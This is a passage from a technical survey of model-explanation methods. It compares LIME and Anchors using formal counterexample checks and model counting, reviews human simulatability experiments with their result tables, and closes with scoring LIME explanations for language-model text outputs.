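| Amphibian | Tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The formula contains one statement for each branch, such as "if the animal gives milk, the mammal score is 0.3615". A deeper tree needs one statement for each path from its root to a leaf. To test a rule A for an input x, the solver looks for an input z that makes all of this true:

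z satisfies A, and z obeys the model's formula, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

The solver searches for a counterexample to the rule. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every possible input.

The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with a rule that fixes hair, milk, teeth and fins at the snake's values. A toad has the same values for all four features, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail and is not venomous. The toad is in the dataset, so this counterexample is a real animal. The model also does not use hair or teeth, so two of the rule's four conditions cannot affect its output.

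The scores show how weak the rule is over all combinations of features. Once milk and fins are fixed, the model's other five features can take 32 combinations. The model predicts "reptile" only if the animal has a backbone, has no feathers, doesn't have six legs, and has either a tail or venom. Only three of the 32 combinations meet these requirements.

### Sufficient reasons and how to find them

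In symbols, a set S of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction at x if, for every possible input z,

zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S implies f(z) = f(x)

The set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. For the pit viper, one minimal sufficient reason is that it has a backbone, a tail, no legs, no feathers, no milk and no fins. Venom is unnecessary because even the lower reptile score of −0.0445 is higher than the other six scores. If the reason includes venom, the tail becomes unnecessary instead. For a bear, "milk" is enough on its own, since no other class can score as high as 0.3615.

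Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find a minimal sufficient reason by deletion:

1. Start with all the features of x, which together fix the prediction.
2. Choose a feature and ask the solver whether the rest of the set still guarantees the prediction.
3. Delete the feature if the answer is yes, and keep it for good if the answer is no.
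4. Continue until every feature has had one test.

The algorithm needs only one pass, with one solver query per feature, because a feature that cannot be removed from a set still cannot be removed after other features are dropped. On the earlier four-feature model, it returns {a=1, b=1} regardless of the order in which it tests the features, while the one-rule Anchors search could end with an unnecessary c=1.

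The order in which features are tested matters when an input has several minimal reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues explained a network that tells handwritten 1s from 3s. When they tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the algorithm deleted the top of the image and kept the bottom, which is logically correct but gives a person little idea why the network classified the image as a 3. The results were more sensible when they started with pixels far from the centre. A model may therefore still use a feature that is missing from a sufficient reason, as with venom in the pit viper example.

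### How many anchors have a counterexample

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* applied the solver to LIME and Anchors explanations on five datasets. The adult, recidivism and lending datasets came from the 2018 Anchors paper. The other two were German credit and COMPAS, which contains records on criminal defendants. For each dataset, the researchers trained a boosted tree model with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, then explained its prediction for every distinct record.

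LIME returns weights, so the researchers treated its top features as a rule that fixes those features' values. They chose how many features LIME would return based on the size of a minimal sufficient reason the solver had already found. The last two columns below give the average number of conditions.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME feature sets with a counterexample | Conditions in an anchor | Conditions in a minimal sufficient reason |
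|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors fail most often where they are much shorter than a sufficient reason. On German credit, the average anchor has 2.2 conditions, but guaranteeing the prediction takes about nine. LIME had the right number of features to name, so its lower failure rates on four of the datasets do not show that it identifies the important features better. On German credit, it could name about four times as many features as an anchor did, and 85.3% of its sets still failed.

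The recidivism result is compatible with the 2018 experiments, in which anchors for boosted trees had a precision of 94.8% on held-out records from the same dataset. The two studies trained different models, but both figures could be true of the same model, because a single exception among all possible combinations of values is enough for the solver to reject an anchor.

### Counting the exceptions

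Counting the exceptions to an anchor is more informative than showing that one exists. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) count the inputs that satisfy an anchor and calculate what share of them get the explained prediction.

The researchers used binarised neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1. Such a network translates directly into true-or-false statements. Networks with about 25 neurons per layer still produced formulas with 80,000 to 290,000 clauses, too many to count the solutions exactly, so the researchers used ApproxMC3, a program that estimates the number of solutions. With their settings, it guarantees only an 80% probability that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, but earlier studies had found a typical error of about 4%.

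The study computed anchors for 300 inputs from each of three datasets, at a threshold of 0.95. The reported precision averaged about 0.99. The table gives the mean gap between the reported and counted precision.

| Dataset | Gap over all inputs | Gap near the explained input |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the adult data, the counted precision was therefore around 65%. In the 2018 experiments, anchors for another neural network had a precision of 95.6% on held-out adult records. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are unrealistically high for several datasets. But Anchors estimated precision on D, which copies the free columns from real rows, while the count gives every combination of values the same weight. The gap comes mostly from the difference between those two populations. The researchers note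 that ordinary random sampling could have measured precision over all inputs efficiently, so the lower figures are not a result of using a logic-based method.

The gap near the explained input is harder to dismiss, since an anchor is a local explanation. However, an input counts as "near" here if it satisfies the rule and differs from the explained input in at most half of the remaining features. If a rule leaves nine yes-or-no features free, this neighbourhood contains 256 inputs, 126 of which differ from the explained one in four features. Most of the inputs are therefore near the neighbourhood's outer edge, and the definition does not exclude impossible records.

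### Rules with a computed precision

Decision trees make it easy to count inputs exactly. Each leaf covers a block of inputs, the blocks never overlap, and a block's size is the product of the numbers of values it allows for each feature. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses this to find short rules whose precision over all inputs is known exactly.

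In their example, three features have four, four and two possible values, which makes 32 possible inputs. A minimal sufficient reason for one of them fixes two features and covers four inputs. Fixing only the third feature covers 16 inputs, and 15 of those get the same prediction. Accepting a precision of 93.75% instead of 100% quadruples the coverage.

When the threshold is below 100%, deletion can return a rule that contains a shorter valid rule, even though no single condition can be removed. This can happen because adding a condition can reduce precision. In the four-feature model, for example, the empty rule has a precision of 0.4375, and adding d=0 lowers it to 0.25. Such results were rare in the experiments. On every dataset, at least 96% of the rules that deletion found were minimal.

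Izza and colleagues compared their rules with anchors on up to 500 training records per dataset, using a 95% threshold for both. They ran Anchors twice, once with the training data as its source of samples and once with uniformly drawn inputs. They always measured precision over all possible inputs, weighted equally. Each cell gives the average number of conditions, then the average precision.

| Dataset | Computed rules | Anchors, training data | Anchors, uniform inputs |
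|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.3; 98.6% | 7.0; 76.8% | 10.0; 93.7% |
| Dermatology | 4.1; 99.7% | 4.8; 32.9% | 13.1; 87.2% |
| Chess endgames | 4.0; 98.1% | 7.9; 69.4% | 3.6; 97.3% |
| Letter recognition | 8.0; 99.5% | 13.2; 71.3% | 13.7; 66.3% |
| Soybean disease | 6.4; 99.8% | 8.6; 33.6% | 19.2; 75.0% |
| Spambase | 3.8; 96.5% | 6.3; 63.3% | 28.0; 65.3% |
| Texture | 5.4; 99.4% | 16.5; 32.2% | 17.5; 31.6% |

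The low figures for anchors based on training data come from testing them on a population that Anchors had not sampled. The runs with uniform inputs are stronger evidence against Anchors, because their sampling was supposed to match the test. In those runs, precision rose on five of the seven datasets but passed 95% on only one, and the rules were often several times longer than the computed ones.

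Even this may not be a fair test of Anchors' guarantee. A mismatch between the software's samples and the inputs used for the measurement is a more likely explanation for the gap between estimated and measured precision than bad luck in sampling, which could not plausibly turn a true precision of 32% into an estimate above 95% for rule after rule. Izza and colleagues mention that the Anchors code can generate samples from outside the distribution a user gives it.

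A person with access to the tree can find a precise rule in about a hundredth of a second, while Anchors took between one second and 14 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. On the texture data, more than 80% of the features in an average anchor were not on the path that the explained input follows through the tree. Such features can matter when a rule doesn't fix every feature on the path, because a changed input may then take another branch. A rule that fixed every feature on the path would not have needed them.

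### Which inputs should count

Much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators, and João Marques-Silva is an author of all the studies above. There is a serious objection to their conclusion that anchors are mostly incorrect. A single counterexample is enough to fail the solver's test, but an anchor is only meant to reach 95% precision on Anchors' own distribution, so an anchor that meets that standard will usually fail the test. For example, if a rule leaves nine yes-or-no features free, 512 inputs satisfy it. The model could contradict the rule on 25 of them and the rule would still meet a 95% threshold on those 512 inputs.

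Many possible inputs, such as an unmarried husband, also never occur in practice. A rule that fails only on such inputs will not mislead anyone about a real applicant. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, acknowledges that the results for boosted trees could be criticized for this reason.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much this objection matters. They searched the training data for if-then rules that had no exceptions there, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and stopped the solver from using inputs that break them. They did this for 62 versions of 24 datasets and three types of model, including decision lists, which apply the first matching rule in an ordered list. The table gives the average share of explanations without a counterexample.

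| Model | Anchors, all inputs | Anchors, permitted inputs | LIME, all inputs | LIME, permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% | 6.1% | 31.1% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| Binarised networks | 6.6% | 70.1% | 8.2% | 47.9% |

For boosted trees, 86% of anchors failed when the solver could use any combination of feature values, but only 27% failed when it was limited to combinations that fit the patterns in the data. Most of the failures therefore depended on combinations that never appeared in the training records. This is the best evidence that the headline failure rates overstate the problem for ordinary use. Even the 27% that still failed may be as precise as claimed, since an anchor can have a few realistic exceptions and still be 95% precise.

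The correction can also exclude possible inputs, since a combination may be missing from the training data only because it is rare. On average, fewer than 1% of test records broke any given rule, but the method extracted about 2,000 rules per dataset. An unseen record could easily break several of them, and the solver would then treat a real person's record as impossible.

Restricting the inputs can also produce misleading reasons. Yu and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 when at least two of the features a, b and c are 1. Suppose that a and b are always 1 in the data when c is 0. For the input (1,1,0), "c is 0" is then a sufficient reason for the output 1, because the model outputs 1 on every permitted input where c is 0. Yet changing c from 1 to 0 can only change this model's output from 1 to 0, never from 0 to 1. As with Lakkaraju and Bastani's two matching features, the explanation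 predicts the output on real data but is wrong about how the model works.

Marques-Silva answers the defence of Anchors by arguing that people will take a rule as a guarantee. The 2018 paper introduces an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter", and he says a reader who believes this will overlook features that can reverse the decision. He concludes that nobody should use such explainers where trust matters, especially where an error could be catastrophic.

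The complaint about wording is fair, although the same paper's formal definition includes the precision threshold. Software could prevent much of the confusion by printing the precision and the population beside each rule. Someone for whom a single exception matters, such as an engineer certifying a safety system, could still reasonably demand an exact check. For routine predictions, a short rule with a few known exceptions may be more useful than a long one with none. None of these studies tested how people read the rules.

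A counterexample can be useful even to someone who accepts 95% precision, because it is a specific input that a person can judge. The toad exposes a real fault in the pit viper rule, but an impossible input such as an unmarried husband would not.

### The cost of exactness

Exact rules are usually longer, but background knowledge can shorten them. For example, a rule that includes "husband" doesn't also need "married". For boosted trees on the adult data, Yu and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient reasons averaged 5.0 conditions when they had to hold for all inputs, and 2.8 when they had to hold only for inputs that the background knowledge permits. For binarised networks, the average fell from 7.5 conditions to 3.0.

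The running time depends mainly on the type of model. In the five-dataset study, Anchors took 0.20 seconds per explanation on the adult data, and turning a failed anchor into a minimal sufficient reason took another 0.41 seconds. On German credit, the repair took 8.3 seconds, or 63 seconds to find the smallest possible reason. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, however, the exact method was faster than Anchors, taking 0.08 seconds for boosted trees and 0.2 seconds for binarised networks, compared with 0.35 and 11.4 seconds for Anchors.

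Exact checks are much harder for ordinary neural networks. The networks Ignatiev and colleagues tested in 2019 had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On tables with 9 to 32 columns, finding a minimal sufficient reason took a fraction of a second on average, but the reason contained about 60% of the features, and for some records the algorithm could not delete any. For images of handwritten digits, the search took 53 seconds and kept about 500 of the 784 pixels. A rule that fixes 500 pixels at exact brightness levels will almost never apply to a second image, so its perfect precision is of little use on unseen inputs.

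In 2023, Marques-Silva listed practical exact methods for decision trees, decision lists, random forests and boosted trees, but still described scale as a problem for neural networks. The main obstacle is the number of solver queries, because each one involves the whole network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by starting with a much smaller network in place of the original and adding detail only where the proof requires it. The resulting reasons are still provably sufficient for the original network. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) keeps the feature-by-feature deletion and aims to make the logical problem easier to solve.

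*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) deletes many pixels at once. It tests them as a group because either of two pixels may be unnecessary while the other stays, but deleting both can change the prediction, as with "superb" and "wonderful" in the earlier film review. It computes an upper limit on how far the whole group could push the score towards another class, and deletes the group if a push of that size would not change the prediction. These limits are pessimistic, so FAME may keep some unnecessary pixels, which an exact solver can remove afterwards.

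For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds and kept 322 features on average, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features for the best earlier method. For a similar network that recognises digits, FAME followed by the exact solver took 34 seconds and kept 114 pixels, compared with 57 seconds and 160 pixels for the earlier method alone. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

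These guarantees no longer cover every possible input, only those where each deleted pixel changes by at most 0.05 for digits or 0.01 for traffic signs, on a brightness scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. They cover the same picture with faint noise added, but not a second photograph of the same sign.

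## Experiments in which people predict the model

Readers can misremember an accurate explanation or apply it to the wrong inputs. Tests in which a program applies the explanation cannot detect these errors. Some researchers therefore show people explanations of a model and ask them to predict its outputs. Simulatability is how well people can do this.

There are two main tests. In forward simulation, people study some explained predictions and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its prediction and explanation, and predict the output for a changed version of that input. For example, if a model has rejected a loan applicant, people in the forward test would predict its decision for a different applicant, while people in the counterfactual test might predict its decision for the same applicant with a higher income.

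In some forward tests, people also see an explanation for the same input on which they have to predict the model's output. These tests are much easier and provide little evidence about unseen inputs, because the explanation may reveal the output. For example, LIME's weights and baseline add up to roughly the model's output.

### When people may decline to answer

In the 2018 Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student worked with one explainer on the adult data and the other on the recidivism data. They browsed 10 predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for 10 random test records. They then predicted how a system that answers questions about photographs would answer 20 questions, both before and after seeing explanations.

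The students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision is calculated only from the answers they gave. In the table, "answered" is the share of items they did not skip, and "seconds" is the average time per prediction.

| Task and explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, Anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, Anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, Anchors |
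|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Adult, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Recidivism, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Recidivism, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First photograph | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second photograph | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

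Users were clearly more precise with anchors than with LIME on both photographs and on the adult data after one explanation. On the first photograph, LIME users were less precise than people without explanations, whose precision was 61.5%. But anchors had no advantage on the adult data after two explanations, or on the recidivism data after one.

LIME users answered more often than anchor users in every comparison, and about twice as often on the adult data after one explanation. This fits the concern that a list of weights does not show which inputs it applies to. Anchor users were faster throughout, although skipping a question may take less time than answering it. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and many said rules were easier to apply than weights, especially when combining several explanations.

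Only about 13 students used each explainer on each tabular dataset, which gives about 130 test items for each combination. After seeing one anchor for recidivism, students answered only about 32 of these items. The precision of LIME users on recidivism fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second explanation. This may be partly because users had difficulty combining two lists of weights, but a drop this large also suggests that the estimates are unstable.

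### When people must answer every question

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the test to require an answer on every item, because they thought that letting people abstain favours overly specific explanations. They also made sure that the model was right on only half of the test items. Otherwise, people can do well without understanding the model. The neural network for the adult data was 83% accurate, so someone who always guessed a person's true income correctly would also predict the model correctly 83% of the time.

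The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 predictions with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. Any improvement between rounds should therefore come from the explanations or from answering the same questions twice.

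Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses on the adult data and on sentences from film reviews. The table gives participants' accuracy before they saw the explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The last two rows regroup the responses in the first two by type of test.

| Responses | Accuracy before | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
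| Tabular | 70.74% | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Text | 62.67% | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +1.71 ± 9.43 |
| Forward test | 69.71% | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +0.86 ± 10.48 |
| Counterfactual test | 63.13% | +5.25 ± 10.59 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |

LIME's gain on tabular data is the only statistically significant one in the table (p = .014). If LIME had no effect, a change at least this large would occur in about 1.4% of such experiments. The p-value for Anchors on tabular data is .234. Neither method clearly helped on text.

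These results don't show that LIME is better than Anchors, even on tables. The two gains differ by 6.24 points, and the 95% interval for that difference is about ±12 points if we treat the two groups as independent. Hase and Bansal also tested three other explainers, for a total of ten combinations of method and data type. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below .005, which LIME's result would not meet.

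One of their text items shows why requiring an answer puts anchors at a disadvantage. The model labelled the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the label of "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The new sentence doesn't contain "bittersweet", so the rule doesn't apply and gives no information about the label. A careful participant would choose "I don't know" if that were an option, but otherwise has to guess.

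The model labelled the changed sentence as negative. Readers who assumed that the prediction changes whenever the rule stops applying would have been right, but an anchor does not imply that its conditions are necessary. LIME's explanation was misleading because it listed five words with weights below 0.04 and a baseline of 0.91, so its surrogate would still predict a positive label without any of those words. After seeing explanations from various methods, people gave the right answer in only 7 of 13 responses.

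Such cases are common because the test is designed so that half of the changed inputs receive a different prediction from the original, and a precise anchor will rarely apply to those.

### How abstention changes the ranking

The two designs can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an anchor applies to 10% of test items and readers who use it are right on 95% of those, while a list of weights applies to every item and its readers are right on 75%. Without any explanation, readers are right 60% of the time. If readers may abstain and only their answers count, the anchor scores higher, at 95% against 75%. If they must answer every item, readers with the anchor are right on 95% of the items it covers and 60% of the rest, or 63.5% overall, so the weights score higher.

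The 2018 results contain the same conflict. Multiplying precision by the share of items answered gives roughly how many right answers people gave per 100 items, and the rest of their answers were wrong.

| Task and explanations seen | LIME, right | LIME, wrong | Anchors, right | Anchors, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one | 61 | 28 | 43 | 0 |
| Adult, two | 71 | 8 | 54 | 8 |
| Recidivism, one | 54 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
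| Recidivism, two | 46 | 17 | 43 | 2 |
| First photograph | 41 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Second photograph | 41 | 13 | 27 | 0 |

LIME users gave more right answers in all six comparisons, while anchor users were more precise in four. If we subtract wrong answers from right ones, each method leads in three comparisons. For the tabular data, we can also estimate how accurate users would have been if forced to answer, by treating each "I don't know" as a coin toss. Anchors would then lead on the adult data after one explanation (72% to 66%) and on recidivism after two (71% to 64%). LIME would lead on the adult data after two (81% to 73%) and on recidivism after one (77% to 62%).

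The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. People with anchors made fewer mistakes because they knew when not to answer. That is valuable if they can check the model or pass a difficult case to a colleague, but a rule that rarely applies is less useful to someone who has to act on every case. The study designs also differ in other ways, including the balance of right and wrong predictions and the number of explanations, so abstention may not explain the whole difference in results.

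*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) uses an intermediate design that scores abstentions instead of ignoring them. Most right answers earned 2 points, wrong answers −1 and "I do not know" 0, so answering raises a person's expected score whenever they have more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Applying this scoring to the 2018 figures would put LIME ahead in four of the six comparisons.

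Jalali and colleagues compared LIME with SHAP, not with Anchors. Their 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science. The model sorted Boston homes into three price bands. The researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "F1" so that participants could not rely on their knowledge of housing. Participants saw one example from each band, with an explanation, then predicted the model's output for two homes it had misclassified.

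Participants predicted the model's output correctly in 20 of 48 responses with LIME and 15 of 44 with SHAP, not much better than the one in three expected from guessing. After they studied more explanations, including some of misclassified homes and homes near the decision boundary, the figures rose to 31 of 48 and 23 of 44. LIME's total score was then significantly higher than SHAP's. But participants answered the same questions about the same homes both times, and no group repeated the test without the extra explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

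About three quarters of the participants said the explanations did not give them enough information to judge a new example. The ranges in LIME's explanations confused many of them. For example, the explanation for one low-priced home might include F1 between 0.26 and 0.36, while the explanation for another might include F1 below 0.26. These ranges are LIME's bins, but participants had expected explanations for homes in the same price band to agree.

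Stating a range can still help when its meaning is clear. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change to an input would alter the prediction. Explanations that gave an interval of values significantly improved people's understanding compared with a control group, while those that gave a single value did not. However, the types of explanation did not differ significantly in how well they helped people imitate the model.

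### Remembering rules and weights

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants could not look back at the explanations, so they had to rely on memory, and some found it hard to retain what they had learned from the 16 examples. In the counterfactual test, they could still see the explanation of the original input. Anchors raised accuracy by less than one percentage point in the forward test and by nearly six in the counterfactual test. The confidence intervals are too wide to establish a difference between the tests, but we would expect one if people found the rules hard to remember.

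A larger experiment, with 340 people, supports this explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision-tree rules with a weighted sum. Each explanation described the whole model, so nobody had to work out where it applied, and the researchers chose test items on which each kind of explanation matched the model 90% of the time. People had to answer every question. They could see the explanation while predicting in half of the conditions and had to recall it in the rest.

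When people could see the rules, they predicted the model's output correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms (edible or poisonous) and 74.8% for wines (high or low quality). When they had to recall the rules, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. A person who forgets one threshold in a tree can follow the wrong branch, but someone who forgets the exact weights may still remember that alcohol counts towards high quality.

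Neither format was better overall. For mushrooms, people predicted the model more accurately with rules in view (78.7%) than with weights in view (65.6%), probably because the features affect that model's output less linearly. For wines, they predicted more accurately from remembered weights (72.3%) than from remembered rules (63.9%). When they had to change one feature of a wine to reverse the model's prediction, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules.

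The experiment removed the main difference between the two methods, which is that an anchor states the region where it applies. Whether rules or weights worked better then depended on the model and on whether people could see the explanation. A preference for either format in itself is therefore unlikely to explain the results for Anchors and LIME.

Training with weights can also help people predict the model on inputs shown without explanations. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained 335 people on 10 predictions in each of two sessions. Some saw no explanations, some only the weights that supported the prediction, and some the weights for and against it. The weights came from LIME or SHAP, depending on the dataset. Everyone then predicted the model's outputs on new inputs without explanations. The groups that had trained with weights generally did significantly better, although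 the pattern varied between datasets.

Some of this advantage may come from extra practice. During training, people with explanations predicted each example twice, before and after seeing the weights, while the others predicted it once. The researchers also excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results apply to people who understood the display.

In the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people who could see the weights for and against a prediction roughly added them up, often looking only at the longest bars. Without the explanations, only 32% to 65% still seemed to add up remembered weights, depending on the dataset. The rest concentrated on a few features that had seemed important in general. They may have treated a local weight as a fact about the whole model, which is the same mistake people make when they remember "not" as a positive word.

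### Explanations that do not help

Explanations can also make people's predictions of a model worse. In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) had 23 crowd workers predict the outputs of models of the adult data before and after reading explanations, using forward and counterfactual tests. MaNtLE is a language model that reads about ten records with a model's predictions and writes a rule in ordinary English. The table gives the share of cases in which people's predictions improved or got worse.

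| Explanation | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% |
| Anchors | 19% | 31% |
| LIME | 15% | 38% |

LIME and Anchors both hurt people's predictions more than they helped here, whereas Hase and Bansal found gains for both on the same dataset. Differences between the participants may explain part of this, since Hase and Bansal tested trained students and screened them for understanding. MaNtLE's rules also describe a group of records, while LIME and Anchors each start from one record. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 23 workers. Participants in a separate survey of 25 people found anchors informative but liked them less overall because each covered so few cases.

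People can understand a model poorly even when the explanation is faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes according to whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A coloured band marked the part of the line that supposedly determined the class. The band overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each person saw only one level.

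| Overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% of the items right. At an overlap of 70% or less, nobody got more than three quarters right. Even with fully correct explanations, many people stayed near 50%, while others did very well. Faithfulness therefore mattered, but it was not enough for many readers. It is unclear whether reducing the overlap from 100% to 85% lowers accuracy, because the estimated loss of 6.6 points had a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7.

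Baer and colleagues' results suggest that a small rise in a surrogate's R² in the earlier fidelity tests may not help anyone predict the model. However, they used coloured bands and invented data, so their percentages do not translate into R² values for LIME. They also showed people an explanation of each test item, and applying an explanation of one input to another is probably harder.

### Ratings and confidence

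People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them predict the model. Hase and Bansal had participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind a prediction. On text, LIME averaged 4.78 and Anchors 3.86, although neither clearly improved participants' accuracy at predicting the model. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Both intervals include zero, so the results are no evidence of a link between ratings and accuracy, though they don't rule out a modest one.

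Baer and colleagues found that people who rated their understanding of the AI more highly predicted it better only when the explanations were fully correct. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such ratings, because users normally don't know how correct an explanation is.

In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), people rated LIME above another method, though the other method helped them more in predicting the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six explanation displays, including those of LIME and Anchors, and found that people trusted a model less when they understood the explanation better. Some of the models were biased, so lower trust can be the right response. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers. Explanations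 raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Algorithms in place of people

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers first test explanations on an algorithm. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) calls this algorithm an agent, a machine-learning model that receives an input and its explanation and learns from examples to predict the explained model's output. If the agent can't work out the output from the explanation, people probably can't either.

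For adult income, an agent trained on 16 examples reached an accuracy of 94.2% with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% without explanations. Chen and colleagues point out that the human accuracies from Hase and Bansal follow the same order, at 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%.

The agreement between the agent's and people's rankings is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent saw the explanation of the item it had to predict, while people in the forward test saw explanations of other items. The human figures also appear to combine the forward and counterfactual tests. The agent reached 100% with LIME after more training, but it may have just learned to add up the weights. With only three conditions, two unrelated rankings would also agree by chance one time in six.

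Chen and colleagues' own experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk provide a better check, because people and agents did the same task. In one experiment, both had to say whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. Agents trained on 16 examples scored 94.5% with LIME and 52.5% with SHAP, while groups of 20 people scored 69.4% and 41.4%. A positive LIME weight often indicates directly that the output would rise, but a positive SHAP value does not. In another experiment, which tested whether they could detect that someone had replaced missing ages in the training data with the average age, people scored 67.4% with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME, so an explainer that helps with one question may be useless for another.

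Agents of this kind can show how much information an explanation contains, but not how much of it a person will use. The *CoAX* study therefore simulated forgetting, limited attention and the ways of reasoning that researchers had observed in interviews. The average accuracy of its simulated people correlated closely with that of the real ones (0.988), but the researchers had fitted the simulation to the same participants' answers. For people who saw weights for and against a prediction, a small neural network also fitted better than *CoAX* on a measure that penalises extra parameters (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

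Agents are most useful for discarding explanations that contain too little information before a study with people. They can't show whether a reader will notice that an anchor no longer applies, unless they make the same mistakes as people. Language models that replace human readers have a further weakness. They can predict the answer without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes.

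## Tests on language models

A large language model can act as a classifier. If a prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, the model's probabilities for those two words give a score, and LIME and Anchors work as they do on any text classifier. But people mostly ask such models for summaries, answers or advice. The output is then text instead of a class, the prompt may contain thousands of words, and every query costs money.

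### Scoring text outputs

LIME needs a number for every sample. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, describe two ways to get one. If the software provides the model's probabilities, the score is the average log probability of the original output y when the model receives the changed prompt x:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

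Here ℓ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the output. A part of the prompt gets a large weight if removing it makes the original output much less likely.

Some commercial models return only text. For these models, LIME has to run each changed prompt and measure how similar the new output is to the original. One measure compares numerical representations of the two texts, and another uses a separate model to estimate whether one text implies the other.

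The explanation depends on the measure used to compare outputs. If the original summary is "The company made a profit" and a changed prompt produces "The company made a loss", a measure based on shared words would rate the two as nearly identical, while one based on implication should rate them as clearly different.

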